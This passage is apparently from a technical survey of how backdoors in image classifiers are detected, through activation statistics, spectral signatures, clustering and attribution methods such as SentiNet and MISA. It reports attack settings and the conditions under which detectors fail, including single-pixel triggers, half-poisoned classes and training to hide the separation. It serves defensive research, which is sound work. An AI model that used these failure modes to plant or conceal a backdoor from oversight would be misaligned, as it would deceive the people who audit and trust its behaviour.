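| Remove direction from weights | Clean accuracy | 82.8% | 82.0% |

Removing the direction weakened the backdoor far more than it hurt ordinary classification. The clearest example with a patch is a BadNets model on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. The averages exclude this model because its attack success rate was only 78.7%. Removing the direction cut that rate to zero and raised the share of triggered images classified correctly from 18.7% to 80.7%, almost the same as clean accuracy. The main exception was an attack that blends a faint picture into the whole image. In one CIFAR-100 model with that backdoor, the attack still worked 53.9% of the time after removal.

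Subtracting the direction was less reliable than removing it from the weights. Karayalçin and colleagues did not tune how much of it to subtract, and they changed only one layer at a time, so these figures probably understate what is possible.

### A patch on its way through the layers

The same directions show where in the network the trigger information is. For a fixed patch, adding the all-token direction set off the backdoor from the earliest layers. Adding the summary-token direction had no effect in those layers, but became effective later, over a span of two or three layers. This suggests that the information about the patch is at first in the tokens for the tiles it covers, and reaches the summary token, which decides the answer, only later.

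The early all-token result is unsurprising. The first step of a vision transformer is a linear function of the pixels, so adding the average difference at that point is roughly the same as pasting the patch into the picture. A clean network would also represent a white square in its early layers. The summary token is more informative, because a change there shows that the network has turned the patch into evidence for a class.

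Subtler triggers reached the summary token sooner. Karayalçin and colleagues studied one attack that slightly warps the image, one that adds a faint pattern tailored to each image, and one that reduces the number of colour levels. All three make small changes throughout the image, so each token can carry evidence of the trigger by itself. A patch, by contrast, requires the network to detect a particular pattern in one place and then pass the result on. In models backdoored with the tailored pattern, the summary-token direction began to work around the fifth or sixth of the 12 layers.

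Trigger size alone doesn't explain the difference, however. The blended picture covers the whole image, but the network's early layers behaved much as they did for a patch. Each tile contains a different part of the picture, so the network has to detect a different pattern in each place.

The same contrast appeared in two other kinds of vision transformer fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet. With a patch, the all-token direction worked from the earliest layers, while the summary direction worked only in the last few. (One of the two models has no summary token, so the average over all tokens replaced it.) With the warping trigger, the all-token direction worked only after a few layers, while the summary direction already worked around the middle layers.

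Patches were also harder for other inputs to imitate, because small changes to an image can't easily reproduce a visible square. Karayalçin and colleagues searched for changes to clean images, of at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel, that would change the network's answer. In models with the warping or colour-level trigger, changes that sent an image to the target class often moved the middle-layer activations along the backdoor direction, exploiting the network's detector for subtle distortions. With the BadNets patch, the activations showed little alignment with the backdoor direction until the final layers, and even there the alignment was weaker.

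All of this required knowing the trigger, because the direction comes from pairs of images that can't be made without it. Karayalçin and colleagues say that their method is a research tool, not a defence. They also built a detector that needs only the weights, but it failed on patch triggers. The clear direction means that the information is present in the network, but a detector that has only trusted images must find it without knowing the trigger.

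### Separation depends on depth

A detector that examines the wrong layer can miss even a strong backdoor. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) followed clean and triggered images through convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. Their BadNets attack used a 2×2 square as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 5%.

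At each layer, they averaged the activations of some clean images from the target class to get a reference point, or centroid. They then measured the cosine similarity between this centroid and the activations of other images:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They compared only images that the network put in the target class, so a difference in the predicted label can't explain the results.

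In the early layers, clean and triggered images were about equally similar to the centroid. The gap widened with depth and peaked in the second half of the network, where clean images had begun to move towards the target class but triggered images had not. In later layers, the backdoor took effect and the triggered images moved towards the target class too. Jebreel and colleagues call the layer with the widest gap the critical layer. They could usually locate it from clean images alone, because it was either the layer where clean images jumped furthest towards the centroid or one of the two layers before it.

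The gap is small at the start of the network partly because the patch affects few positions there. With padded edges, a 3×3 filter that moves over a 32×32 image one pixel at a time gives a response at 1,024 positions. A 3×3 patch in the corner can affect only 16 of them. If the similarity is computed over the whole layer, a strong response at those positions may hardly change it, even when the layer contains a filter dedicated to the patch. Later layers combine information from larger areas, so the patch can affect a larger share of the activations.

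At the output end, the network has to give triggered images and real members of the target class the same label. As their features become more alike, the evidence of why each image received that label can disappear. With BadNets on the traffic signs, the features of clean and triggered images looked similar in the last layer before the fully connected ones. On CIFAR-10, with a different network, they were still well separated at that point. Zhu and colleagues found that training can also matter. In a plot of the features of an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, images with the BadNets patch formed an isolated group if the network had first been trained on clean ImageNet pictures, but mixed with clean images if it had been trained from scratch on the poisoned data.

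An attacker can try to remove the separation. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis (Extended Abstract)* (2024), Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li trained a network to minimize the angle between clean and triggered images at every layer. The attack success rate stayed about the same and their detector caught slightly fewer triggered images, but clean accuracy fell so far that they expect a user would reject the network. A better method of hiding the backdoor might reduce clean accuracy less.

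Many earlier detectors used only the activations from the last layer before the fully connected ones. In Jebreel and colleagues' BadNets tests, one such detector, which clusters those activations, flagged 99.52% of the triggered images on CIFAR-10 but only 0.30% on the traffic signs.

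## Scoring activations

The builder of an activation detector chooses a layer, records its activations on the trusted images, and fits a description of normal activations to them. The detector then scores each new image by how far its activations at that layer depart from that description. Scoring takes little compute. Lyons Keenan and colleagues note that it typically needs one forward pass per image.

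### Mahalanobis distance

A common description of "normal" is a mean and a covariance matrix. Let a be the list of activations that a new image produces, μ the average over the trusted images, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together. The Mahalanobis distance D is given by

D² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

If the activations are uncorrelated, D² is the sum of their squared distances from their means, measured in standard deviations. D² also depends on how unusual the combination of activations is when they are correlated. Suppose two activations have standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. An image that puts both 2 above their means gets a D² of about 4, because the two usually rise together, while an image that puts one 2 above and the other 2 below gets a D² of 80.

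In *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this score with 1,000 trusted images and no access to the training data. They read the activations of an 18-layer network just after its convolutional layers. With the BadNets patch, the AUROC was 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on the GTSRB traffic signs, averaged over ten runs. The attack success rate was above 98% on both datasets, so failed triggers had little effect on the AUROC.

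Xian and colleagues also give a rule for choosing the threshold. The builder scores n trusted images and sets the threshold so that a share

1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of them fall below it. If new clean images come from the same distribution, the false positive rate is then at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 images and δ = 0.05, the square root comes to 0.043. To guarantee a false positive rate of 5%, the detector may flag only images that score higher than 99.3% of the trusted ones, and the formula can't guarantee a rate below 4.3% at all.

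### How far a trigger has to move the activations

To see when this kind of score works, consider a simplified layer with 512 activations that are independent and normally distributed on clean images, each standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a clean image, D² is then the sum of 512 squared standard normal variables, so it has mean 512 and variance 1,024.

If a trigger shifts some activations by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, it adds λ = δ₁² + δ₂² + … to the mean of D² and 4λ to its variance. Both sums have hundreds of terms, so a normal distribution approximates them well. The AUROC is the probability that a triggered score exceeds a clean one. The difference between the two scores has mean λ and variance 1,024 + 1,024 + 4λ, so

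AUROC ≈ Φ(λ / √(2,048 + 4λ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. A trigger that moves three activations by 6 standard deviations gives λ = 3 × 36 = 108. The fraction is 108 / 49.8 = 2.17, and the AUROC is about 0.985.

| Shift | λ | AUROC of D² | AUROC if the direction is known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One activation by 3 | 9 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Eighteen activations by 1 | 18 | 0.65 | 1.0 |
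| Three activations by 6 | 108 | 0.985 | 1.0 |
| Three activations by 10 | 300 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Eighteen shifts of 1 and three shifts of 6 have the same sum, but the three larger shifts have six times the sum of squares, which is why neurons dedicated to a patch help this detector so much. The last column is for a detector that is given the direction in which the trigger shifts the activations. It measures only how far an image lies in that direction, and its AUROC is Φ(√(λ/2)). It can easily detect a shift of 3 in even one activation. Without the direction, random variation in the other 511 activations nearly hides that shift.

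Real patch triggers seem to cause large shifts in activations. *UNIT* (2024) selects the neurons responsible for a backdoor in an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network and compares their activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images. Activations were much higher on the triggered images. In a network without a backdoor, the distributions for images with and without the same patch were indistinguishable.

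### Cleaning a poisoned training set

Activation clustering and spectral signatures, two widely used methods from 2018, are for a defender who has the whole training set and wants to remove the poisoned images from it. This defender is better placed than one who has only trusted images because, as Xian and colleagues point out, they have both clean and poisoned examples, though without labels. Hundreds of poisoned images that all shift the same way can reveal the direction of the shift, which puts the defender closer to the situation in the last column of the table.

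Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, train a network on the untrusted data and record its last hidden layer's activations for every training image. For each class, they reduce each image's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, then split the images into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm repeatedly assigns each image to the nearer of two centres and moves each centre to the average of its images.

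K-means always returns two clusters, even for a class without any poisoned images, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The fastest way is to compare their sizes. When Chen and colleagues poisoned 15% of an MNIST class, one cluster held about 15% of the images, whereas clean classes split more evenly, at worst 70 to 30. A slower but more reliable test is to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and have it classify the excluded images. The retrained network gives most legitimate images the label they already had, but gives most poisoned images the label of the class they came from.

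On MNIST, with a small pattern in the corner and 10% of the data poisoned, clustering the activations correctly separated poisoned from clean images 99.97% of the time, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. On American traffic signs with a Post-it-like patch, accuracy was 100% at both poisoning levels tested. When Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, accuracy was still 99.9%. Their explanation is that the network had to learn to tell a 4 from a 7 or an 8, but not a 7 from an 8.

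Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction of the shift itself. For each class, they subtract the average activations ā and find the direction v along which the remaining differences vary most. Each image then gets the score

τᵢ = ((aᵢ − ā)·v)²

The defender removes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the defender thinks an attacker could have added, and retrains the model from scratch.

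This works if v points from the clean images to the poisoned ones. Suppose a share ε of the class is poisoned, and the centres of the two groups are a distance Δ apart. This separation adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the centres. If that is large compared with the variation within each group, v will point nearly along that line. Tran and colleagues prove that Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε is enough, where σ² is the largest variance within either group in any direction. Their bound requires the centres to be about 7.7σ apart when 10% of the class is poisoned, and about 11σ apart when 5% is. They did not try to find the smallest constant, so smaller gaps may be enough.

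The CIFAR-10 triggers were single pixels, X shapes and L shapes. Each attack added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a target class of 5,000. In 34 of 36 runs, at most 14 poisoned images remained after the removal, and often none did. The length of the activation vector, which ignores direction, separated poisoned images from clean ones much less well.

### The single-pixel exception

Near-perfect detection has a reported exception: clustering is said to separate clean and poisoned images poorly when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10. That is plausible, since k-means tends to split a class along its largest differences. If the pixel shifts the activations less than, say, the difference between birds in flight and birds on a branch, the clusters will follow the birds. Chen and colleagues did not test this case, but Tran and colleagues ran their spectral method on two inconspicuous single-pixel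 triggers, a grey pixel that could be part of a cloud behind a plane and a brown one that could be dirt on a car. Judging by the attack success rates, these were also the two runs in which more than 14 poisoned images survived:

| Trigger | Poisoned images added | Attack success rate | Poisoned images missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grey pixel | 250 | 74.2% | 57 |
| Grey pixel | 500 | 89.8% | 7 |
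| Brown pixel | 250 | 83.3% | 24 |
| Brown pixel | 500 | 92.0% | 0 |

The method missed many images only when the backdoor was weak. Wu and colleagues also found that single-pixel backdoors on CIFAR-10 were weak, so a poor score on such a trigger may be due more to the backdoor than to the detector.

The misses did little harm when the goal was to clean a training set. After the network was retrained with the 57 remaining images, the grey pixel worked only 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. When a detector screens images one by one, no retraining follows to make up for a miss, so each miss is a wrong answer that someone may act on.

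### When half of the class is poisoned

Both methods assume that poisoned images are a minority of their class. An all-to-one attack can break this assumption at a modest poisoning rate, because it puts all the poisoned images in one class. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 10% of the training images puts 5,000 mislabelled images into a class that has 5,000 real ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) therefore distinguishes the poisoning rate of the whole training set from that of a class.

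Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested this with a 3×3 white square and a small network, averaging over five runs:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned share of target class | Attack success rate | Poisoned images flagged by clustering | Spectral AUROC | Highest possible spectral AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.96 |
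| 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.545 | 0.78 |

At 10%, the backdoor was strongest and both detectors failed. Clustering probably failed because Tamang's version flags a cluster only if it makes up at most 35% of its class, a safeguard against flagging clean classes. It flagged nothing in these runs. Even with the safeguard, it flagged about 3% of the images in two of the five runs on unpoisoned data. Jebreel and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 31% for activation clustering on CIFAR-10, probably because k-means splits clean classes too.

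Tamang does not explain the spectral failure, but the scoring formula may explain it. If a fraction ε of the class is poisoned and the centres of the clean and poisoned groups are Δ apart, the class average lies between them, εΔ from the clean centre and (1 − ε)Δ from the poisoned one. When 9% of the class is poisoned, the poisoned centre is about ten times as far from the average as the clean one. When half the class is poisoned, the two centres are equally far from the average on opposite sides, and because the score is squared, it doesn't show which side an image is on. The proof by Tran and colleagues requires ε to be below one half.

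The milder decline from 1% to 5% mostly results from how Tamang computes the AUROC. Each image's score is its rank within its own class, so every clean class also has images with top ranks. Even a perfect ordering within the target class could not raise the AUROC above the values in the last column.

### What the choice of layer changes

Tran and colleagues' method detected the trigger in many of the later layers but not in the pixels. On average, it removed the most poisoned images at the second-to-last residual unit (a block of layers). Chen and colleagues got better results on MNIST from the last hidden layer alone than from several layers together.

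Neither choice is reliable for every network. Activation clustering missed nearly all the BadNets images on GTSRB when Jebreel and colleagues tested it on MobileNetV2, a compact network. Yet *NCCR* (2025) reports a score of 0.9991 for activation clustering on the same attack and dataset with a 34-layer residual network.

The detector that Jebreel and colleagues built uses clean images to choose which layers to score. It picks the layer where clean images jump furthest towards the centroid of their predicted class, along with the two layers before it. It then adds up an image's cosine similarity to the centroid of its predicted class at those three layers, and flags the image if the sum is more than 2.5 standard deviations below normal. This caught 99.38% of BadNets images on CIFAR-10 and 99.99% on GTSRB, with false positive rates of 1.35% and 6.23%. *DUP* (2025) also uses clean data to choose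 layers, for language models, and adds up the Mahalanobis distances at those layers.

The same shifts are also harder to detect in a wider layer. For d activations, the approximation above becomes Φ(λ / (2√(d + λ))). Tamang's layer has 128 channels at 64 positions each, or 8,192 activations. Three shifts of 6 standard deviations gave an AUROC of 0.985 among 512 activations, but would give only about 0.72 among 8,192. Averaging each channel over its positions leaves 128 values, but it can also dilute the response to a patch. If the positions were independent and only one responded, a shift of 6 standard deviations at that position would shift the average by only 0.75 of its standard deviation.

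### One mean or one for each class

A detector can fit one mean to the activations of all the trusted images, or fit one for each class and compare a new image with the mean of its predicted class. With a single mean, the covariance has to cover the differences between classes, so dog-like activations look normal even in an image that the network classifies as an airplane. Class means can expose this mismatch because dog-like activations are far from the airplane mean. Chen and colleagues found that the activations of poisoned images stay close to those of their original class, so class means should help detect patch triggers.

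Fitting each class separately leaves fewer images for each fit. A trusted set of 1,000 images has only 100 for each CIFAR-10 class, far too few to estimate a separate covariance matrix of 512 activations. A common compromise is to give each class its own mean and pool the covariance across classes.

Using class means may improve detection only slightly. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) compares scoring with and without them on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, class means raised the AUROC by at most 0.045 and made no difference for the easiest attack. Results could differ for backdoors, since a triggered image contains strong evidence of two classes at once.

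### Estimating the covariance

The covariance matrix of 512 activations has 131,328 separate entries, and 1,000 images give only a rough estimate of them. Inverting the matrix magnifies the errors, especially in directions where the trusted images happen to vary little. With 512 images or fewer, the matrix has no inverse. If the activations are normally distributed, the 1,000 images used for the fit will have an average D² of about 512, but new clean images will average about 1,050. A threshold based on the fitted images would therefore flag nearly everything, so the builder needs to set the threshold with trusted images that were not used in the fit.

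Xian and colleagues deal with this by shrinking the estimate towards a simpler one:

M = (1 − β)S + β (tr(S)/d) I

Here S is the covariance matrix of the sample, tr(S)/d is the average variance of the d activations, I is the identity matrix, and β is a number between 0 and 1. As β increases from 0 to 1, the score moves from the ordinary Mahalanobis distance toward plain distance from the mean, which treats all directions alike.

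These refinements made little difference for the BadNets patch. Plain distance had an AUROC of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on GTSRB, compared with 1.0 and 0.99 for the shrunken Mahalanobis distance. For a trigger that slightly warps the whole image, plain distance had an AUROC of 0.41 on CIFAR-10 and the Mahalanobis distance had 0.93, so a test using only the patch would have shown little benefit from including the covariance.

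### Results from 2026

Some activation detectors still don't find patches reliably, despite the near-perfect scores from 2018 and 2023. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, compared nine methods for cleaning training sets, repeating each test ten times. They included only attacks with a success rate above 80%. The table below shows the BadNets patch results for the six detectors that work directly with activations or their gradients. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

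| Detector | What it looks for | CIFAR-10, 1% poisoned | CIFAR-100, 5% poisoned | Tiny ImageNet, 1% poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCAn | Two groups within a class | Missed the poisoned class | 95.6% / 0.0% | 99.8% / 0.0% |
| Beatrix | Unusual combinations of activations | 62.4% / 3.9% | 26.5% / 3.6% | 99.9% / 51.5% |
| FLARE | Separation across several layers | 7.0% / 0.2% | 88.1% / 0.0% | 100% / 0.0% |
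| AGPD | Unusual activation gradients | 70.8% / 0.0% | 1.5% / 0.1% | 99.7% / 0.3% |
| SPECTRE | A more robust spectral signature | 94.8% / 0.1% | 82.8% / 0.9% | 50.8% / 0.5% |
| SCR | A shared shift from clean images | 98.2% / 1.0% | 99.4% / 0.5% | 100% / 0.1% |

Each of the five older detectors did badly on at least one dataset, and SPECTRE did so even though Yang and colleagues gave it the target class and the number of poisoned images. These results call for some caution because SCR is their own method and they ran its competitors themselves. The figures also aren't comparable with an AUROC, because they depend on each detector's threshold. A detector that ranks images well within a class can still flag nothing if it first labels the class clean.

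SCR starts with 30 trusted images per class. For each training image, it finds the weighted average of trusted activations from the same class that is closest to the image's activations, and subtracts that average from them. It then looks for a direction in which many of the residuals in a class shift together. If the shift is much stronger in one class than in the others, SCR scores that class's images by how far they lie along that direction.

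Yang and colleagues replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered, and averaged the results over all the attacks they tested. Using a plain class mean instead of the tailored average lowered the true positive rate from 99.7% to 90.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.8% to 44.4% on Tiny ImageNet. When they scored every class instead of only the suspicious ones, the method flagged about half of the clean images because it also found accidental directions in clean classes.

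They also scored images by the size of the leftover, ignoring its direction. The true positive rate fell to 70.2% on CIFAR-10, 16.0% on CIFAR-100 and 25.5% on Tiny ImageNet. The example with 512 activations had the same problem, because variation in irrelevant directions hid a small shift. SCR can avoid this only because the training set contains poisoned images, which it uses to estimate the direction.

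## Scoring attributions

An attribution detector looks for the parts of an image that determined the network's output and checks whether they are unusual. When a network recognizes a dog, the pixels with high attributions should mostly be on the dog. If someone adds a patch and the network classifies the image as an airplane, the pixels with high attributions should be on the patch. Detectors compute attributions with several methods, and the choice of method affects how well they find patches.

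### Integrated gradients

The gradient, which is how fast the output changes as a pixel changes, is a simple measure of that pixel's contribution, but it can miss a decisive pixel. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only reason the output is 1. The same can happen once a patch has pushed the probability of "airplane" close to 1, because small changes to the patch then make little difference.

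Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image b, usually all black, to the actual image x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output for one class, i is a pixel, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The pixels' attributions add up to F(x) − F(b), the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. In the example with one variable, x gets an attribution of 1.

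A pixel that equals the baseline always gets an attribution of zero, because xᵢ − bᵢ is zero. With a black baseline, a black patch would therefore get no attribution even if it set off the backdoor every time.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute attributions at the network's last convolutional layer, where the features correspond to parts of objects but still have positions in the image. Each filter k in that layer produces a grid of activations Aᵏ. Grad-CAM first gives each filter a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score y with respect to its activations:

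wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

where Z is the number of positions in the grid. It then combines the grids into one heatmap:

L = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the heatmap shows only evidence in favour of the class.

Grad-CAM is fast because it needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, but its heatmaps are coarse. For the older networks VGG-16 and AlexNet, the grid is 14×14, so each cell covers 16×16 pixels of a 224×224 image. A 3×3 patch would fill only 9 of those 256 pixels. Earlier layers often have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that heatmaps from those layers are much worse at telling classes apart.

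### Why the patch should stand out

In the earlier example, a dog picture has an "airplane" score of 1, and a single unit raises it to 13 by adding 12 when it detects a 3×3 square. If a black image scores 0 for "airplane" and doesn't activate the unit, the integrated gradients for "airplane" must add up to 13. The unit depends only on the nine pixels of the square, so those pixels get all 12 of its points. The remaining point is spread over the whole picture. The square covers less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 image but gets about 92% of the total, or 1.33 per pixel, compared with an average of about 0.001 for the other pixels. In a real picture of an airplane, the score comes from many features, so the attribution is less concentrated.

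In real networks, attributions outside the patch can be large and cancel each other out, and the concentration theorem of Sikka and colleagues applies to last-layer features, not pixels. We therefore have to test whether the map picks out the patch.

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, applied seven attribution methods to 36 backdoored ImageNet networks. They drew a box around the region each method highlighted, restored the original pixels inside it, and checked whether the network now classified the image correctly. When the trigger was a 40×40 square in the corner, restoring the pixels in Grad-CAM's box corrected the classification of every image on a ResNet-50 network but only 13% on VGG-16, where Grad-CAM tended to mark a small region inside the square. Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies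 of the image, can uncover the entire trigger. In their own measurements, however, the overlap between LIME's box and the true trigger averaged only 31% to 57% of the total area they covered in the 18 networks with a single target class.

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 attribution methods with an edge detector, which marks outlines in an image without using the network. Most methods struggled to locate the patch better than the edge detector did. Only occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat it. Five others did modestly better on average, and integrated gradients was not one of them. These patches were harder to locate than a fixed white square because they were pictures, such as a smiley face or a strawberry, with blurred edges and varying colours, pasted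 at random positions.

*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) shows that ignoring the sign of the attributions when displaying them can change which regions stand out, especially in small images. Anyone who reports a result on CIFAR-10, where the images are small, should therefore state whether they kept the sign.

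A map that misses part of the trigger is a bigger problem for removing the trigger than for detecting it. Lin and colleagues found that the network sometimes still gave the attacker's answer after they had restored most of the patched area. But if part of the patch can still set off the backdoor, a detector may only need to find part of it.

### SentiNet pastes the region onto other images

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, built a detector on the idea that a trigger works on almost any image, while a dog's ear doesn't turn a truck into a dog. For each new image, SentiNet does the following:

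1. It computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted class and keeps the cells with at least 15% of the maximum value. It also makes versions of this region that leave out areas important for other likely classes, to avoid including ordinary objects.
2. It pastes the region onto 100 clean images and counts how many of them now get the label of the suspicious image.
3. It fills the region with random noise, pastes it onto the same images, and records the network's average confidence.

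SentiNet uses noise as a control because a large region can change a label just by covering the object. When that happens, noise of the same size and shape should also disrupt the network and lower its confidence. A trigger changes many labels, but noise in its place leaves the network confident. SentiNet fits a curve to the number of labels changed and the confidence under noise for clean images, then flags images that fall too far outside it, so it needs no triggered examples.

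Chou and colleagues tested three kinds of localized attack, counting only the malicious images that fooled the network. The true negative rate is the share of clean images that the detector does not flag.

| Attack | Network | True positive rate | True negative rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trojan trigger, tested with random noise | Face recognition | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Trojan trigger, tested with a checkerboard instead of noise | Face recognition | 99.2% | 99.5% |
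| Patch backdoor from poisoned training data | Road signs | 85.0% | 86.9% |
| One adversarial patch | ImageNet | 98.5% | 95.3% |
| Two adversarial patches | ImageNet | 99.2% | 95.3% |
| Average | | 96.22% | 95.36% |

To make a trojan trigger, the attacker designs a pattern that strongly activates chosen neurons, then modifies the network to respond to it. An adversarial patch fools a network that has no backdoor. The averages count each of these attacks twice. If each kind of attack counted once, both averages would be about 94%.

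SentiNet did worst on the only network that had a backdoor from poisoned training data, a stop-sign network from Gu and colleagues with a yellow flower as the trigger. SentiNet missed 20 of the 134 successful attacks and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean signs. Chou and colleagues think this network's 12×12 grid made the heatmaps too coarse, so the extracted regions probably included unrelated parts of the picture.

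The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) places SentiNet in a family of defences that look for a suspicious connected region in an image. Another, Februus, fills in that region with plausible content before the network classifies the image. These defences depend on the trigger being in one place, so they work much better against patches than against triggers that alter the whole image.

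### MISA looks inside the network as well

In *MISA*, Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021) kept the pasting test but used finer attributions, which they also computed for the network's inner layers. They defined attribution by integrated gradients and computed it with DeepSHAP, a related method. For the traffic signs, they used a set of real images as the baseline instead of a black image.

MISA starts with an attribution map of the pixels for the predicted class. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) tests whether this map falls outside the boundary it has drawn around the maps of clean images. If it does, MISA extracts the pixels whose attributions are more than two standard deviations above the map's average. It inserts them into 100 clean images of other classes and flags the original image if the model assigns at least half of these to the original's predicted class. If this does not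 flag the image, MISA repeats the procedure at each activation layer in turn, inserting activations instead of pixels.

Kiourti and colleagues tested 409 backdoored networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, keeping only those with an attack success rate of about 90% or more. Each cell in the table gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate. The rows for size and position overlap, since every patch has both.

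| Trigger | Pixels only | Pixels and inner layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3×3 patch | 93.55% / 2.92% | 99.37% / 12.08% |
| 5×5 patch | 85.12% / 2.39% | 96.91% / 12.74% |
| 8×8 patch | 74.27% / 2.16% | 94.04% / 13.08% |
| Patch at the top | 89.26% / 2.56% | 98.73% / 12.92% |
| Patch in the centre | 68.09% / 2.91% | 89.11% / 13.69% |
| Patch at the bottom | 93.01% / 2.62% | 99.28% / 14.43% |
| Patch with varying pattern and position | 96.41% / 4.46% | 98.52% / 11.27% |
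| Scattered pixels | 67.8% / 1.6% | 97.62% / 13.4% |
| Noise over the whole image | 85.42% / 5.31% | 89.27% / 21.63% |
| Photo filter | 0.34% / 0.6% | 93.98% / 15.37% |
| Smooth pattern over the whole image | 0% / 0% | 98.84% / 9.31% |

It may seem odd that larger patches are harder to detect, but the extraction rule offers an explanation. Suppose that a patch covers a share q of the pixels, and that every pixel in it has an attribution of 1 while all the others have 0. The average is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), so MISA extracts only pixels with attributions above

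q + 2√(q(1 − q))

This cutoff is 0.20 for a 3×3 patch on a 32×32 image and 0.55 for an 8×8 patch, so MISA will lose more of the larger patch if the attribution is uneven. Once the patch covers 20% of the image, the cutoff reaches 1 and MISA extracts nothing. A smooth pattern that covers the whole image has no small group of pixels to extract, but it can still produce a strong response in a few features deeper in the network.

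The patch's position affects detection because objects are usually in the middle of the picture. Clean images already have high attributions there, so a central patch makes the attribution map look less unusual. A patch in the corner is easier to detect partly because the corner normally contributes little to the answer.

Including the inner layers raises the detection rate but also produces more false alarms. MISA flags an image if any layer raises an alarm, so adding a layer can never remove a false alarm. In networks without a backdoor, the false alarm rate was 2.81% with pixels only and 14.72% with the inner layers. These rates are close to those in the table, so most of the false alarms seem to come from the method rather than the backdoor.

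For triggers with a fixed position, MISA's false positive rate ranged from 0.5% on MNIST to 27.7% on Fashion MNIST. Across all the backdoored networks, its AUROC was 0.96, higher than that of STRIP, a detector that blends each image with clean ones. But MISA took about 91 times as long as an ordinary prediction.

### Which parts of MISA do the work

When Kiourti and colleagues removed the pasting test from MISA, the SVM flagged 98.8% to 99.9% of triggered images, but also about 70% of clean ones. They had let the SVM treat up to 70% of its training maps as outliers to avoid missing subtle triggers, and relied on the pasting test to remove the false alarms.

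Without the SVM, and with the pasting test applied to every image, MISA had a true positive rate of 99.4% and a false positive rate of 19.1% on 23 traffic-sign networks. With the SVM, the rates were 97.8% and 12.7%. The pasting test therefore accounts for most of MISA's performance, which limits what we can conclude from it about mechanistic anomaly detection in general. The SVM detects any unusual pattern of attribution, whereas the pasting test checks for features that force the same label onto many images. A backdoor has such features by design, but a model might behave abnormally without any feature that can be cut out and pasted onto other images.

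The detector's performance depended heavily on the choice of layer. Kiourti and colleagues tried six layers separately on traffic-sign networks with various triggers. Layer 12 was the best, with a true positive rate of 98.89% and a false positive rate of 16.02%. Layer 20 detected only 0.18% of triggered images but raised no false alarms, while the other five layers wrongly flagged between 16% and 39% of clean images. Loosening the SVM did not help, so layer 20's low detection rate probably came from the extraction or the pasting test. Someone who tried only layer 20 might conclude that attributions can't reveal backdoors.

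The attribution method matters too. On one traffic-sign network with a square trigger, a version of MISA that used Grad-CAM and no SVM caught 70.7% of the triggered images, with a false positive rate of 4.3%. The full MISA caught 100%, with a false positive rate of 1.2%. Without the SVM, every image gets the pasting test, so leaving it out can't explain the missed images. Grad-CAM's coarse heatmaps are a more likely cause, though a single network is weak evidence.

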